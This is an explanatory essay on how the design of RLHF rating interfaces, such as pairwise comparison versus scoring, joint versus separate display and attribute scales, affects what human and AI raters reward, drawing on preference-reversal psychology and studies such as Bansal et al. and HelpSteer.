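# How the design of rating interfaces shapes what human raters reward in AI responses

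## How a rater's answer becomes a reward, and where the interface enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of the models' responses. A rater reads a request and one or more responses to it, then answers a question on a screen, such as which response is better or how good one response is on a scale from 1 to 7. Raters are usually people, though an AI model can do the same job. The elicitation protocol is everything that goes into obtaining the judgment: the display, the question, the answer scale, the instructions, the time and the tools. The rating interface is the part of the protocol that the rater sees.

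Developers have a lot of freedom in designing that interface but little evidence to guide them. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes interface design as more of an art than a science, since researchers have seldom studied how small changes affect the people using it. The choices matter because a model trained on the raters' answers will produce more of whatever they rewarded, including things they rewarded only because of how the question was asked.

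### From a prompt to a trained model

A language model first learns to continue text. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, before any further training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it answered George W. Bush, then continued with text about state governors, an executive order and fragments of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages of training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

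Developers first train the model on sample requests with good answers, which teaches it to answer requests at all. Then they have a recent version of the model write two or more responses to a prompt, and ask raters to judge them. If several raters judge the same pair, someone has to combine their answers, for instance by majority vote. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) lists this as a separate step.

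Raters cannot judge every response the model writes during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' judgments. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and response. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, trained reward models on fewer than 7,000 pairs of responses, but such a model can then score any response to any prompt.

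In the last step, the original model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the original model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A simpler way to use the scores is best-of-n, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train directly on raters' judgments, so the interface affects them just as much.

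In this later training, developers now combine RLHF with rewards for answers that pass a program's checks, which are possible in mathematics and much of coding. Raters judge what programs can't check. They only pick the better of the two responses on the screen, and both may be wrong.

### What the rater sees

In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees a prompt with two responses, usually side by side, and picks the better one. In a toy example from Lambert's *Lecture 8*, response A is the single word "Paris", while response B adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. The rater prefers B. Many interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. Anthropic's early interface for its model Claude had an eight-step scale from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B, with no midpoint, so every rater had to favor one response. Arena, a public site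 where visitors compare models, allows a tie.

An absolute rating needs only one response on the screen. The rater might read a sentence about Paris and give it a 4 on a scale from 1 (incorrect or unhelpful) to 5 (correct, clear and notably helpful). The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chat products are a two-point absolute scale.

An attribute interface has raters score several qualities of a response separately. For HelpSteer2, a public dataset from the chip company Nvidia, raters scored each of two responses on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang and colleagues report that raters then compared the two, choosing among six strengths of preference, and wrote a justification. Raters could not declare a tie, and the only alternative to stating a preference was an option for cases where neither response was valid.

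Coyne lists the criteria, the wording of the instructions and the answer format among the decisions every RLHF designer has to make, and finds that technical reports often don't give reasons for these decisions.

### How an answer becomes a score

Training on comparisons usually goes through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If the reward model gives the responses scores r_A and r_B, then

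P(rater prefers A) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until the raters' actual choices are as probable as possible under this formula. That comes to minimising, over all pairs,

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The loss is 0.69 when the two responses' scores are equal, 0.05 when the chosen response scores 3 points higher, and 3.05 when it scores 3 points lower.

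The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. A comparison therefore records which response is better but not how good either one is, and two excellent answers can produce the same training example as two useless ones. Training usually discards ties as well. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collects both ratings and comparisons for the same responses, but drops every "equal" answer before training because this loss cannot use it. Even Anthropic's eight-step scale was reduced to which side won. Wang and colleagues try to keep the strength of the preference, for instance by multiplying the loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to how much better the rater found the winner.

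Disagreement among raters still preserves some information about the size of the gap between two responses. If 70% of raters pick A over B, the loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If 95% pick A, the best difference is about 2.9. But with only one rater or a handful per pair, the reward model has to estimate the split from similar pairs.

For absolute ratings the basic loss is squared error. Bansal and colleagues rescale a rating from 1 to 7 into a number a between 0 and 1, so that a 5 becomes roughly 0.67, and minimise

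loss = (σ(r) − a)²

for each response separately. Here the score has a level. The reward model learns that a response is good or bad in itself, and a gap between 6 and 2 counts for more than a gap between 6 and 5. In exchange, the loss treats one rater's 5 as equal to another's and every step on the scale as equally large. Squared error is also lowest at the average, so a response that half the raters score 1 and half score 7 has the same target as one that everybody scores 4. Differences smaller than one step vanish. In Wang and colleagues' data, when two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases.

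A reward model can be trained on attribute ratings with the same squared error, using one output per attribute. These ratings preserve some information about what the rater liked, which an overall score or a comparison does not. If the rater chose a response that was both longer and more accurate, the reward model has to learn from thousands of other pairs which property led to the choice.

### Noticing a feature and valuing it

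A feature is any property of a response that can affect a rater's judgment, such as accuracy, length, formatting or a confident tone. Its weight is how much a difference in that feature changes the chance that raters prefer a response, other features being equal. An interface can change a feature's weight by affecting whether raters notice the feature or how much it matters to those who do.

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose response A is correct but plain, response B is wrong but polished, and every rater values correctness at 2 points and polish at 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale. A rater who notices B's error puts A ahead by 2 − 1 = 1 and prefers A with probability σ(1) = 0.73. A rater who misses the error thinks both responses are correct, so puts B ahead by 1 for its polish and prefers A with probability σ(−1) = 0.27.

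- If 30% of raters notice the error, A wins 0.30 × 0.73 + 0.70 × 0.27 = 41% of judgments.
- If 80% notice it, A wins 0.80 × 0.73 + 0.20 × 0.27 = 64%.

The majority label changes from B to A, even though the raters' values are the same. Giving raters a few more minutes per judgment, or a tool for checking facts, might be enough to cause this.

The flip carries through to the reward model. When few raters notice the error and A wins 41% of the time, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest with A scoring 0.37 below B. When most notice it and A wins 64% of the time, the loss is lowest with A scoring 0.57 above B. If the reward model has learned from other pairs that polish is worth 1, it will assign correctness a value of 0.63 in the first case and 1.57 in the second, although the raters value it at 2 in both. Best-of-n makes the first case worse, because the raters still chose A 41% of the time, but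 a reward model that scores A below B will pick B whenever those are the two candidates.

Hiring more raters does not help. With 101 independent raters, each with a 30% chance of noticing, the majority picks the correct response only about 3% of the time. Pooling answers removes random slips, but not a mistake that most raters share.

A win rate of 41% could also occur if every rater noticed the error but valued correctness at only 0.63. The labels and the reward model would look the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. A fact-checking tool may help raters who overlooked the error, and does nothing for raters who saw it and liked the nicer answer anyway. If the designer thinks those raters are wrong, the interface needs a different question or clearer instructions. To find out which case applies, someone has to interview the raters, or plant errors and see who finds them.

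### Preferences that form during the asking

The illustration assumed that raters arrive with fixed values, which psychologists have had reason to doubt since the 1970s. In the classic study, *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 students pairs of bets with about the same expected value. In one pair, the first bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the second had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Each bet is worth just under $4 on average. The students first said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each.

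The 173 participants picked the safer bet about half the time. But 127 of them priced the riskier bet higher in every pair where they had picked the safer one. Overall, participants chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher in 42.5% of the answers, and did the reverse in 3.1%.

Carelessness does not explain these reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic worked out what would happen if the choice and the price were both error-prone reports of one underlying preference. The model that came closest to their data requires the two kinds of reversal to be equally common, and they were not. In a further experiment, 14 students played for real money and answered everything three times, with reminders of their earlier answers. Eleven still reversed at least some of the time.

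The explanation is that people seem to price a bet by starting from the amount they could win, which is already in dollars, and adjusting it downward for the odds, generally not far enough. They have no such starting point when they choose between two bets. One student in the real-money experiment, challenged over a price, admitted that he had not been thinking of the odds when he set it.

Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), fits this into a broader pattern. An answer format tends to give extra weight to features that come in the same units as the answer. When the prizes were things like restaurant dinners and cinema passes instead of money, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Choosing favours whichever feature people consider most important. When offered two road-safety programmes, 67% of people chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled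 in a missing figure to make the programmes equally attractive, and their figures implied the same choice only 4% of the time. Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while answering, rather than looking one up as economists had assumed.

The format of a question can slightly change what people look at. Kim, Seligman and Kable (2012), in *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, tracked the eyes of 24 people through 100 choices between bets and 100 pricings. People looked a little more often at the probabilities when choosing (4.3 times per bet, against 3.9 for the amounts) and a little more often at the amounts when pricing (6.7 against 6.1). This shift in attention was small compared with the shift in behaviour. For 37% of the pairs, people chose the safer bet both times they saw the pair and then priced the other one higher. The experiment doesn't show whether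 looking at a number more often made people give it more weight. Both numbers were also always in plain view, whereas an error in an AI response is much easier to miss altogether.

The gambling studies support the general point that the answer format can change how much weight people give to different features of what they are judging, but they do not settle whether a comparison and a 1-to-7 rating of the same AI responses will disagree. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of constructed preferences to RLHF and describes the 1971 result as a reversal between choosing and rating on a numerical scale, but the reversal was between choosing and pricing. In earlier work by the two psychologists behind the 1971 study, ratings of how attractive a bet was followed the probabilities, just as choices did.

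An experiment by Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, comes closer to the rater's actual job. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and then justified their choices. On four trials each, the justification page secretly presented the response they had rejected as the one they had picked. They failed to object in 91% of these trials. One participant had chosen a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is linked to the morning star, but then praised the other response, which described Lucifer as a planet, as "specific and accurate". The page no longer showed the two responses together, so some participants may have forgotten what they had read, and the experiment does not show that another format would have led to different choices. Still, participants gave up their judgments so easily that these do not look like settled preferences.

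### When the format should make little difference

One could object that all this concerns close calls. If one response is clearly better, raters should prefer it whether they give a choice, a score or a price. Lichtenstein and Slovic deliberately matched their bets in expected value, which gave the format as much room as possible to influence the answer. Ghafouri and colleagues criticize RLHF data and found raters contradicting themselves in two existing datasets, but they accept that many tasks with clear quality differences plausibly produce stable answers.

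Some evidence from rater data supports this view. When Wang and colleagues' raters strongly preferred one response, the two responses' helpfulness scores differed by 3 or 4 points on the five-point scale in 93.4% of cases. The same raters had given those scores just before comparing the responses, so part of the agreement may come from a wish to be consistent. But Bansal and colleagues collected scores and comparisons independently, and also found that pairs were closer in perceived quality when the two formats disagreed.

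The gambling literature is more mixed. Slovic recounts how the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried in 1979 to eliminate the reversals with better incentives and many controls, but failed. Another group gave the two bets in a pair different expected values and still found many reversals. Later experimenters did eliminate them, in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Rating work is also repetitive, but whether it includes feedback and harsh penalties depends on the employer.

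The stable-answers view seems right for differences that the rater can see. In the illustration, one response is correct and the other is wrong, but the label still flips because most raters miss this large difference in quality.

Close calls also affect the reward model more than one might expect. Wu trained reward models on a public set of comparisons after reversing 30% of the labels. Reversing the pairs with the widest score gaps left the reward signal largely intact, while reversing those with the narrowest gaps nearly destroyed it. An interface is likely to do less damage, since it would tip some of the closest pairs rather than reverse all of them. But milder damage would be hard to detect. Reversing 10% of labels at random lowered the reward model's accuracy at predicting the preferred response by only 0.9 percentage points. As Wu reversed more labels, the correlation between score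 and response length also rose, from 0.16 on clean data to 0.39 with half the labels reversed, even though no rater had noticed length more or valued it more.

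## Choosing between comparing two responses and scoring each one

Anyone collecting judgments of AI responses must decide whether raters will compare two responses or score each one. This choice determines what raters are asked and usually what they see, since raters who compare see both responses together (joint display) and raters who score normally see one at a time (separate display). Most experiments change the question and the display together, so it takes some work to tell which one changed the raters' judgments.

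### What each format has going for it

Raters who compare two responses don't have to decide what a 5 out of 7 means. A strict rater and a lenient one may give the same response a 3 and a 6 and still agree about which of two responses is better. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a Shakespearean-style poem about roses and a lake, which is hard to score. A comparison can also pick up differences smaller than one step on the scale.

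Individual scores are unreliable. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), 48 people read AI responses and rated them from 1 to 100 on a slider. Differences between the responses accounted for only about 24% of the variation in individual scores. The rest came from differences between raters and from noise. Averaging the scores of about nine raters per response raised reliability to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

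Scores record how good each response is, which comparisons do not. Scoring also takes fewer judgments when a prompt has many responses, since five responses need five scores but ten comparisons if every pair is compared. And a score should depend less on which other responses the rater sees. A rater may notice a slightly more confident tone when comparing a response with a plainer one, but miss it when reading the response alone.

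### Two groups of raters, one set of responses

Bansal and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the choice matters. They recruited 26 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to judge 500 pairs of responses written by Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model. Thirteen workers scored the responses one at a time from 1 to 7. The other thirteen compared the responses in each pair and could answer "equally good/bad", but were asked to use that option sparingly. Both groups had the same guidelines, which named accuracy, coherence and harmlessness and left room for personal judgment. In each format, every item got judgments from four workers.

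The researchers then combined three raters' answers in each format and converted the scores into winners, so a response scored 5 beat one scored 4. The table gives the results as percentages of all pairs.

| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: response 1 | Comparison: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores: equal | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Scores: response 1 higher | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Scores: response 2 higher | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

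Ratings and comparisons gave the same result in 40.6% of pairs (13.3% + 13.1% + 14.2%), so the paper's headline finding is that they disagree about 60% of the time.

The 60% figure overstates the conflict because it counts a pair as a full disagreement when one format produced a tie and the other a winner, which happened in 45% of pairs. Both formats produced a winner in 41.5% of pairs, and the winners differed in 34% of those (14.2% of all pairs). Two unrelated sets of answers would have differed about half the time, so the two formats' results are related, though only weakly.

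Bansal and colleagues measured how well raters agree when the format stays the same. They gave full credit when two answers matched and half credit when only one of them was "equal". By that measure, agreement among raters who compared responses was 62.7%. Applying the same rule to the table, which shows agreement between formats, gives 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1%. Switching to another format therefore appears to reduce agreement no more than switching to another person.

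The two figures combine raters differently, however. The 62.7% figure compares the majority answer of three people with a fourth person's answer, while the 63.1% figure compares the combined answers of two separate groups of three. Combining answers removes some noise, so the second figure should be higher if the format made no difference. It is about the same, which could mean that the format has a real effect or, more simply, that scores are noisier than comparisons.

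Both figures are also low in absolute terms. If the scores and comparisons were unrelated but kept the same proportions of ties and winners, the half-credit rule would still give about 56%. Many pairs were probably close in quality, since all the responses came from the same model and raters scored about 80% of them above the middle of the scale. The format hardly mattered when the difference was glaring. For a question about Manchester United's all-time top scorer, one response named Wayne Rooney with 253 goals and the other named "Sir. Ralph Chapman" with 414. Everyone who compared the two chose the Rooney response, and everyone who scored them gave it a 7 and the other a 1.

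### The same people in both formats

Because Bansal and colleagues used different people for each format, some of the disagreement may come from differences between the raters. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, avoided this by having each rater use both formats. Their 33 raters were computer science graduate students with an hour of training. Two raters judged each of 720 pairs from Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. In one task they scored single responses from 1 to 5 for quality. In the other they picked the better response, or neither, and said how much better it was. The tasks took place at different times and in a different order.

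A rater's scores and comparisons agreed in 60% of cases, counting a tie in both as agreement. In another 28%, the rater gave a tie in either the scores or the comparison, but not both. In the remaining 12%, the rater scored one response higher but chose the other in the comparison. That is close to the 14% of all pairs on which Bansal and colleagues' two groups favored opposite responses.

The 12% is smaller than the rate at which two raters disagreed with each other. Two raters picked opposite responses 19% of the time when they compared the same pair, and their scores implied opposite winners 14% of the time when they scored it. With half credit for ties, the same rater's judgments agreed across the two formats 74% of the time, while two raters using the same format agreed 70% of the time.

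Dsouza and Kovatchev describe agreement across formats as weaker than agreement within a format, and suggest that the two tasks may measure different things. But agreement across formats is weaker only after they drop the items on which the two raters disagreed most, which is bound to raise agreement between raters. On the full data, one person's comparisons and scores agreed more closely (a chance-corrected kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) than two people's comparisons (0.40) or two people's scores (0.38).

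They also found an overlap of only about 25% between the items that divided raters in one format and those that divided them in the other. Each format may have its own hard cases, but with two raters per item, large disagreements are partly due to chance, so the overlap could be low even if the same items were hard in both formats.

This design doesn't measure how often people change their minds when the format stays the same. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, provides a rough estimate. Ten people repeated comparisons they had made three days earlier, without seeing their first answers. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in the rest they switched to the other response or moved to "about the same". They kept their preference 74% of the time when they had first called one response much better,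 and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny and the task was different, but the result suggests that a good part of what looks like an effect of format would appear even if the format didn't change.

Dsouza and Kovatchev also found no evidence that comparisons gave better data, and this conclusion seems solid. Developers often prefer comparisons because they believe people find them easier and answer them more consistently, but the two formats produced about equal agreement in this study.

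### Whether the format reaches the trained model

If comparisons and scores differed only by noise, the noise would make a reward model trained on either less accurate, but it would not make the model favor a particular kind of response. Bansal and colleagues tested this by examining how each kind of label affected a model's output.

The researchers had too few human labels to train on, so they used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to generate about 24,600 scores and 46,500 comparisons. Nearly half of the comparisons were ties, which the Bradley-Terry loss cannot use, so the two training sets were about the same size. They trained one reward model on the scores and another on the comparisons. Alpaca then wrote 64 responses to each of 553 new prompts, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest for each prompt. Finally, the researchers had the selected responses judged against those of a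 stronger OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, both by comparing and by scoring.

When people judged by comparing, the responses selected by the comparison-trained reward model won 45.1% of the time, against 39.2% for those selected by the score-trained model and 33.9% for a randomly chosen Alpaca response. When people judged by scoring, the score-trained model did slightly better, improving on the random response by 5.0 points, while the comparison-trained model improved on it by 4.3.

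Each reward model did relatively better when judged in the format that had produced its training labels. One would expect this if each format consistently rewards somewhat different responses and the reward model learns which ones. Noise alone does not explain the result well, because if comparisons simply produced cleaner labels, the reward model trained on them should have won under both kinds of judging.

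The evidence from human raters is weak, though. The reversal is 0.7 points, and with 553 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 4 points. The swing between the two kinds of judging, from a lead of 5.9 points to a deficit of 0.7, is more relevant, but it is only about one and a half standard errors if we treat the four win rates as independent samples. Scoring also produces more ties, which pull the systems closer together because each counts as half a win. The extra ties cannot reverse the systems' order, but they could account for much of the lost lead.

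The pattern is clearer with GPT-3.5 as the judge. Bansal and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different type of reward model. When GPT-3.5 scored the selected responses, the score-trained reward model led by 47.7% to 42.0%. When GPT-3.5 compared them, the comparison-trained one led by 47.3% to 43.9%. Scores and comparisons need different loss functions, which could have caused the reversal, so the researchers converted the scores into winners and used the same loss for both. The reversal remained, at 46% to 42% in one direction and 47.3% to 45% in the other. The gap shrank to about one point in each direction when they further trained Alpaca on the selected responses and then judged a single new response from it.

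In these additional tests, GPT-3.5 both supplied the labels and acted as the judge. The tests show fairly convincingly that a reward model can learn what one AI rater rewards under one format. Bansal and colleagues trained no reward models on human labels, so we still don't know whether human scores and human comparisons would produce reward models that differ in the same way.

### Which features gained weight

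Bansal and colleagues write in their abstract that people give denser responses higher scores but favour accuracy when comparing two responses. Their worked example suggests the opposite.

The prompt in that example asked for a fill-in-the-blank question containing the word "peeling" and set a long list of rules, including a length of 15 to 30 words and only one mention each of PersonX and PersonY. Neither response had a blank. The first asked in a couple of sentences which of two people was better at peeling oranges. The second told a rambling story in which one person begs the other for a sip of orange juice. Two of the three people who compared the responses chose the story, one because it "manages to make a riddle out of it" while the other response was "kind of boring". Three other people scored the story 2, 1 and 2, and listed the rules it broke in their explanations. The first response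 scored 4, 4 and 5.

The same pattern appears in a second example, where the prompt supplied a passage about the video game series Age of Empires and asked what the series was. All three people who compared the two responses preferred the more detailed one. Those who scored the responses gave the more detailed one an average of 4 and the other an average of 5. One of them complained that the more detailed response simply copied the passage and broke off mid-sentence.

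In a third example, both responses were decent. Raters who compared them wrote about what set the two apart, while raters who scored each one wrote about whether it met the requirements, and gave both high marks.

In these examples, raters gave more weight to detail and liveliness when comparing responses, and more weight to following instructions when scoring them. The examples are a few cases selected for the paper from 50 prompts, and the raters had to write explanations, which may have changed how they judged. They cannot establish a general rule, but they are evidence against the one stated in the paper's abstract.

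The study provides little evidence about length. Preferred and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words, and scores did not rise with length either. But the researchers had capped responses at 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, and they note that people may still prefer longer responses in other settings. Broukhim and colleagues made sure that a quarter of their pairs differed by at least 449 characters. Their readers gave longer responses higher scores, although the two responses appeared one after the other rather than side by side, so scoring does not by itself remove a preference for length.

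### What is hard to judge alone

The examples fit an older idea from consumer psychology. The gambling experiments described earlier varied whether people chose between gambles or priced them. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked for the same kind of answer throughout and varied only how the options were displayed.

In one of his experiments, 202 students said how much they would pay for a CD changer. One model held 5 discs and had a sound distortion of 0.003%. The other held 20 discs and had a distortion of 0.01%. All the students knew that less distortion meant better sound. Those who saw both models offered $228 for the one with better sound and $204 for the one that held more discs. Those who saw only one model offered $212 if it was the one with better sound and $256 if it was the one that held more discs.

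Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate without something to compare them to. Few people know whether 0.01% distortion is good or bad, so it barely affects what they offer when they see one model alone, but they can tell that it is worse than 0.003%. Most people have some idea whether 20 discs is a lot, even without a comparison. Hsee hypothesizes that hard-to-evaluate attributes like distortion count for more when options are shown together than when they are shown separately, and the reverse for easy-to-evaluate attributes like the number of discs.

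To check this, Hsee told other students that most CD changers have a distortion between 0.002% and 0.012%. With this range, even students who saw only the 0.01% model could tell that its distortion was poor, and the reversal disappeared. Students offered more for the model with better sound both when they saw the two together ($222 against $186) and when they saw one alone ($222 against $177).

Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, show how much such background information changes a score. They asked 294 students to rate a university applicant from 0 to 10 based on the applicant's result in an unfamiliar exam. With no information about the exam, students gave an applicant with 1,100 points a 5.1 and an applicant with 1,400 points a 5.8. When they knew that 1,100 was the worst possible result and 1,400 the best,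 they gave 3.0 and 8.3.

For AI responses, the hypothesis predicts that joint display adds weight to qualities that vary by degree, such as how complete an explanation is or how lively or confident the writing sounds. A rater who reads only one answer about Age of Empires may not know what it left out. Separate display should give relatively more weight to what a rater can check without a second response, such as a missing blank or a sentence that breaks off. Hsee and colleagues point out that attributes with only two possible values are often easy to judge alone, and many formatting instructions are of that type.

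Whether comparing responses helps raters judge accuracy depends partly on what they already know. Raters who know the relevant fact can spot an error in a single response. Those who don't may notice it only if a second response contradicts the first, so seeing both won't help them when the two responses make the same mistake.

The hypothesis also suggests that the gap between the formats would narrow if raters who score responses first saw examples of poor, average and excellent responses to similar prompts. These examples would serve the same purpose as the distortion range. Experienced raters may learn some of this from judging hundreds of responses. Hsee and colleagues mention that people who see options one after another may recall the earlier ones and compare, so raters rarely judge a response in complete isolation. That would make the effect smaller for them than for students who saw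 a single CD changer.

### Separating the display from the question

Bansal and colleagues ran a small additional test that bears on whether it matters more that raters see the responses together or that they choose instead of scoring. Raters saw both responses together but scored each from 1 to 7. The winners implied by these scores differed from those implied by separate scores in 58% of 500 pairs. That is nearly as high as the 59.4% disagreement between separate scores and choices, even though both sets of scores used the same scale.

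The 58% is consistent with either a strong effect of display or no effect at all, because no new group scored the same responses one at a time. The ratings were so noisy, and ties so common, that such a group's winners might also have differed from the first group's in more than half of the pairs. Most of the disagreement appears to come from the display and very little from the scale, but this can't be confirmed without that baseline.

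Translation research provides a better-controlled test. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators judge machine translations of news texts in three settings. The translators marked the errors in a single translation, marked the errors in two translations shown side by side, or only said which of two translations was better. The same three people judged each translation in every setting.

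Translators who marked errors agreed more when they saw two translations together instead of one at a time. Their agreement rose from 0.23 to 0.36 for English to German and from 0.22 to 0.25 for Chinese to English, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When translators only picked the better translation, agreement was 0.24 for both language pairs, hardly better than when they marked errors in one translation at a time. So showing two translations together helped most when translators also had to look for specific errors.

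The translators were also more consistent about marking the same mistake in both translations when they saw the two together. The share of errors marked consistently rose from 27% with separate display to 68% with joint display for Chinese to English, and from 45% to 79% for English to German. Practice or greater care may explain some of the increase, because consistency also rose, to 47% and 64%, for pairs of translations that had not been shown together.

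In Chinese to English, joint display also led the translators to mark more accuracy errors. This is the clearest sign in any of these studies that a display can affect what people notice, rather than how much they care about it. The researchers had no answer key, however, so they could not tell whether the additional errors were real. The same translation systems largely came out ahead in all three settings. Translators also have an advantage over most raters of AI responses, because the source text shows them what the correct answer should contain.

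### AI models as raters

Experiments with AI raters are cheaper and can be larger, and they isolate single features, which the human studies do not. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a response becomes more appealing without becoming better. They took pairs of responses from MT-Bench, a public set of chatbot conversations, and recorded which response in each pair an AI rater preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, wordier and more learned, or more flattering, with instructions not to change its factual claims, even wrong ones. The AI rater then judged the pair again.

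The rewritten response now won in about 35% of cases when raters compared the two responses directly, and in about 9% when they scored each one separately from 1 to 7. The gap was similar for all three styles and for all four raters, which were models of different sizes from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families.

Scores may seem robust partly because they are less sensitive to differences between responses. In a second dataset, AI raters judged only whether responses followed formatting instructions, and both responses in each pair followed all of them. The raters gave the two responses identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases, whereas they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. Ties were correct here, but in general a format that produces many ties will also produce few reversals, whether or not the rater judges well.

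A further test by Tripathi and colleagues largely answers this worry. They made one response break one, two or all three of its formatting instructions. When the style was unchanged, comparisons and separate scores both usually favored the better response. When the faulty response also sounded assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, particularly if it had broken only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of separate scores hardly changed. In this test, then, separate scores did reflect the difference in quality and were less affected by assertiveness.

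This fits the evaluability hypothesis. A somewhat more assertive tone is hard to notice in isolation and easy to notice next to a plainer response, while a reader can check a formatting rule in either display. In the experiments on people, however, joint display tended to lead to the more sensible answer. Hsee and colleagues describe a study in which students who saw only one serving of ice cream valued 7 ounces in an overfilled small cup more highly than 8 ounces in a larger cup that looked half empty. When they saw both side by side, they valued the larger amount more. The two sets of results seem to conflict because joint display makes differences of degree easier to notice whether or not they matter. The attribute that was hard to judge alone was the amount of ice cream in the first case, which matters, and tone in the study by Tripathi and colleagues, who had deliberately made it irrelevant.

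The best format should then depend on the responses, as *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) found for AI raters. On ordinary pairs from MT-Bench, OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with human preferences 69% of the time when comparing and 52% when scoring. Ties lower the scoring figure because they count as misses whenever the humans had a preference. On 319 pairs in which one response looked good but failed to follow the instruction, GPT-4o did slightly better when scoring (88%) than when comparing (86%). The gap was much wider for the older, weaker GPT-3.5, which reached 52% when scoring but only 36% when comparing, below the 50% expected from guessing.

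Jeong and colleagues also tested whether the AI raters had failed to detect the flaws or had detected them and chosen the flawed response anyway. They had a rater write down the strengths and weaknesses of both responses before choosing, then examined 100 cases in which it chose wrongly. In 64 of them, it had correctly described what was wrong with the response it then picked but, at least in its written reasoning, had given the flaw too little weight. A tool that points out errors would not have helped much in those cases.

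A mixed procedure did help. The AI rater first analysed each response without seeing the other, then compared the two using both analyses. On the deceptive pairs, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 36% to 54% and GPT-4o mini's from 68% to 78%. Asking for a separate analysis of each response while both were in view helped GPT-4o mini very little, so the gain came from hiding the other response during the analysis. On ordinary pairs, the mixed procedure made GPT-4o mini about 3 points less accurate and did not change GPT-4o's accuracy.

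An interface for people could copy this by showing each response alone, asking for a short note on it, and then displaying the two together. This would take more of the rater's time, and Jeong and colleagues tested the method only on AI models. Raters might also stick to the first impressions they wrote down, and the final comparison would then add little.

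## Asking about separate attributes and wording the question

When the AI raters in Jeong and colleagues' experiments chose wrongly, they had often described the flaw correctly, but an overall verdict does not show that. Scoring each quality separately would at least record the flaw. It might also change the verdict, because raters who have to score correctness must think about it. Both benefits depend on raters being able to judge one quality without being influenced by the others, which is hard.

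### The HelpSteer scales

The scales that HelpSteer2's raters used come largely from an earlier Nvidia dataset. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, had raters score each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes, with a written description of every level:

- **Helpfulness** is how useful the response is overall. A 0 misses the essence of what the user wanted, and a 4 fully fits the spirit of the request.
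- **Correctness** covers accuracy and completeness. A 4 has no errors and leaves out nothing necessary, a 2 mixes correct and incorrect information, and a 0 is entirely wrong, irrelevant or doesn't attempt the task.
- **Coherence** is whether the response is clear, consistent with itself and free of repetition.
- **Complexity** runs from language a child could follow (0) to the professional language of an expert (4).
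- **Verbosity** runs from as concise as possible (0) to particularly long, wordy or detailed (4), given what the prompt calls for.

The scales for helpfulness, correctness and coherence run from bad to good. Complexity and verbosity have no best value, since a level of complexity that suits a lawyer is too high for a ten-year-old. Verbosity is rated relative to the prompt, so two responses of the same length can get different scores if their prompts differ. For a yes-or-no question, a bare "yes" is succinct, while a "yes" that restates the question and gives reasons is verbose. A response can get the top verbosity score of 4 through either repetition or rich detail.

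Correctness overlaps with helpfulness by definition. In one of the scored examples for raters, the task is to summarize a passage about blue light in two sentences. The first response only copies the passage's opening sentence. Nothing in that sentence is false, but the response gets a 1 for correctness, presumably because it leaves out nearly everything the summary needed. It gets a 0 for helpfulness and a 4 for coherence. Raters who learn from examples like this will often give similar scores for correctness and helpfulness, even if they judge carefully.

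### From one rater to three

For the original HelpSteer, about 200 raters in the United States completed a training course and a test on 35 sample responses. Each prompt had four responses, all from the same Nvidia model, and one rater scored each response independently of the others.

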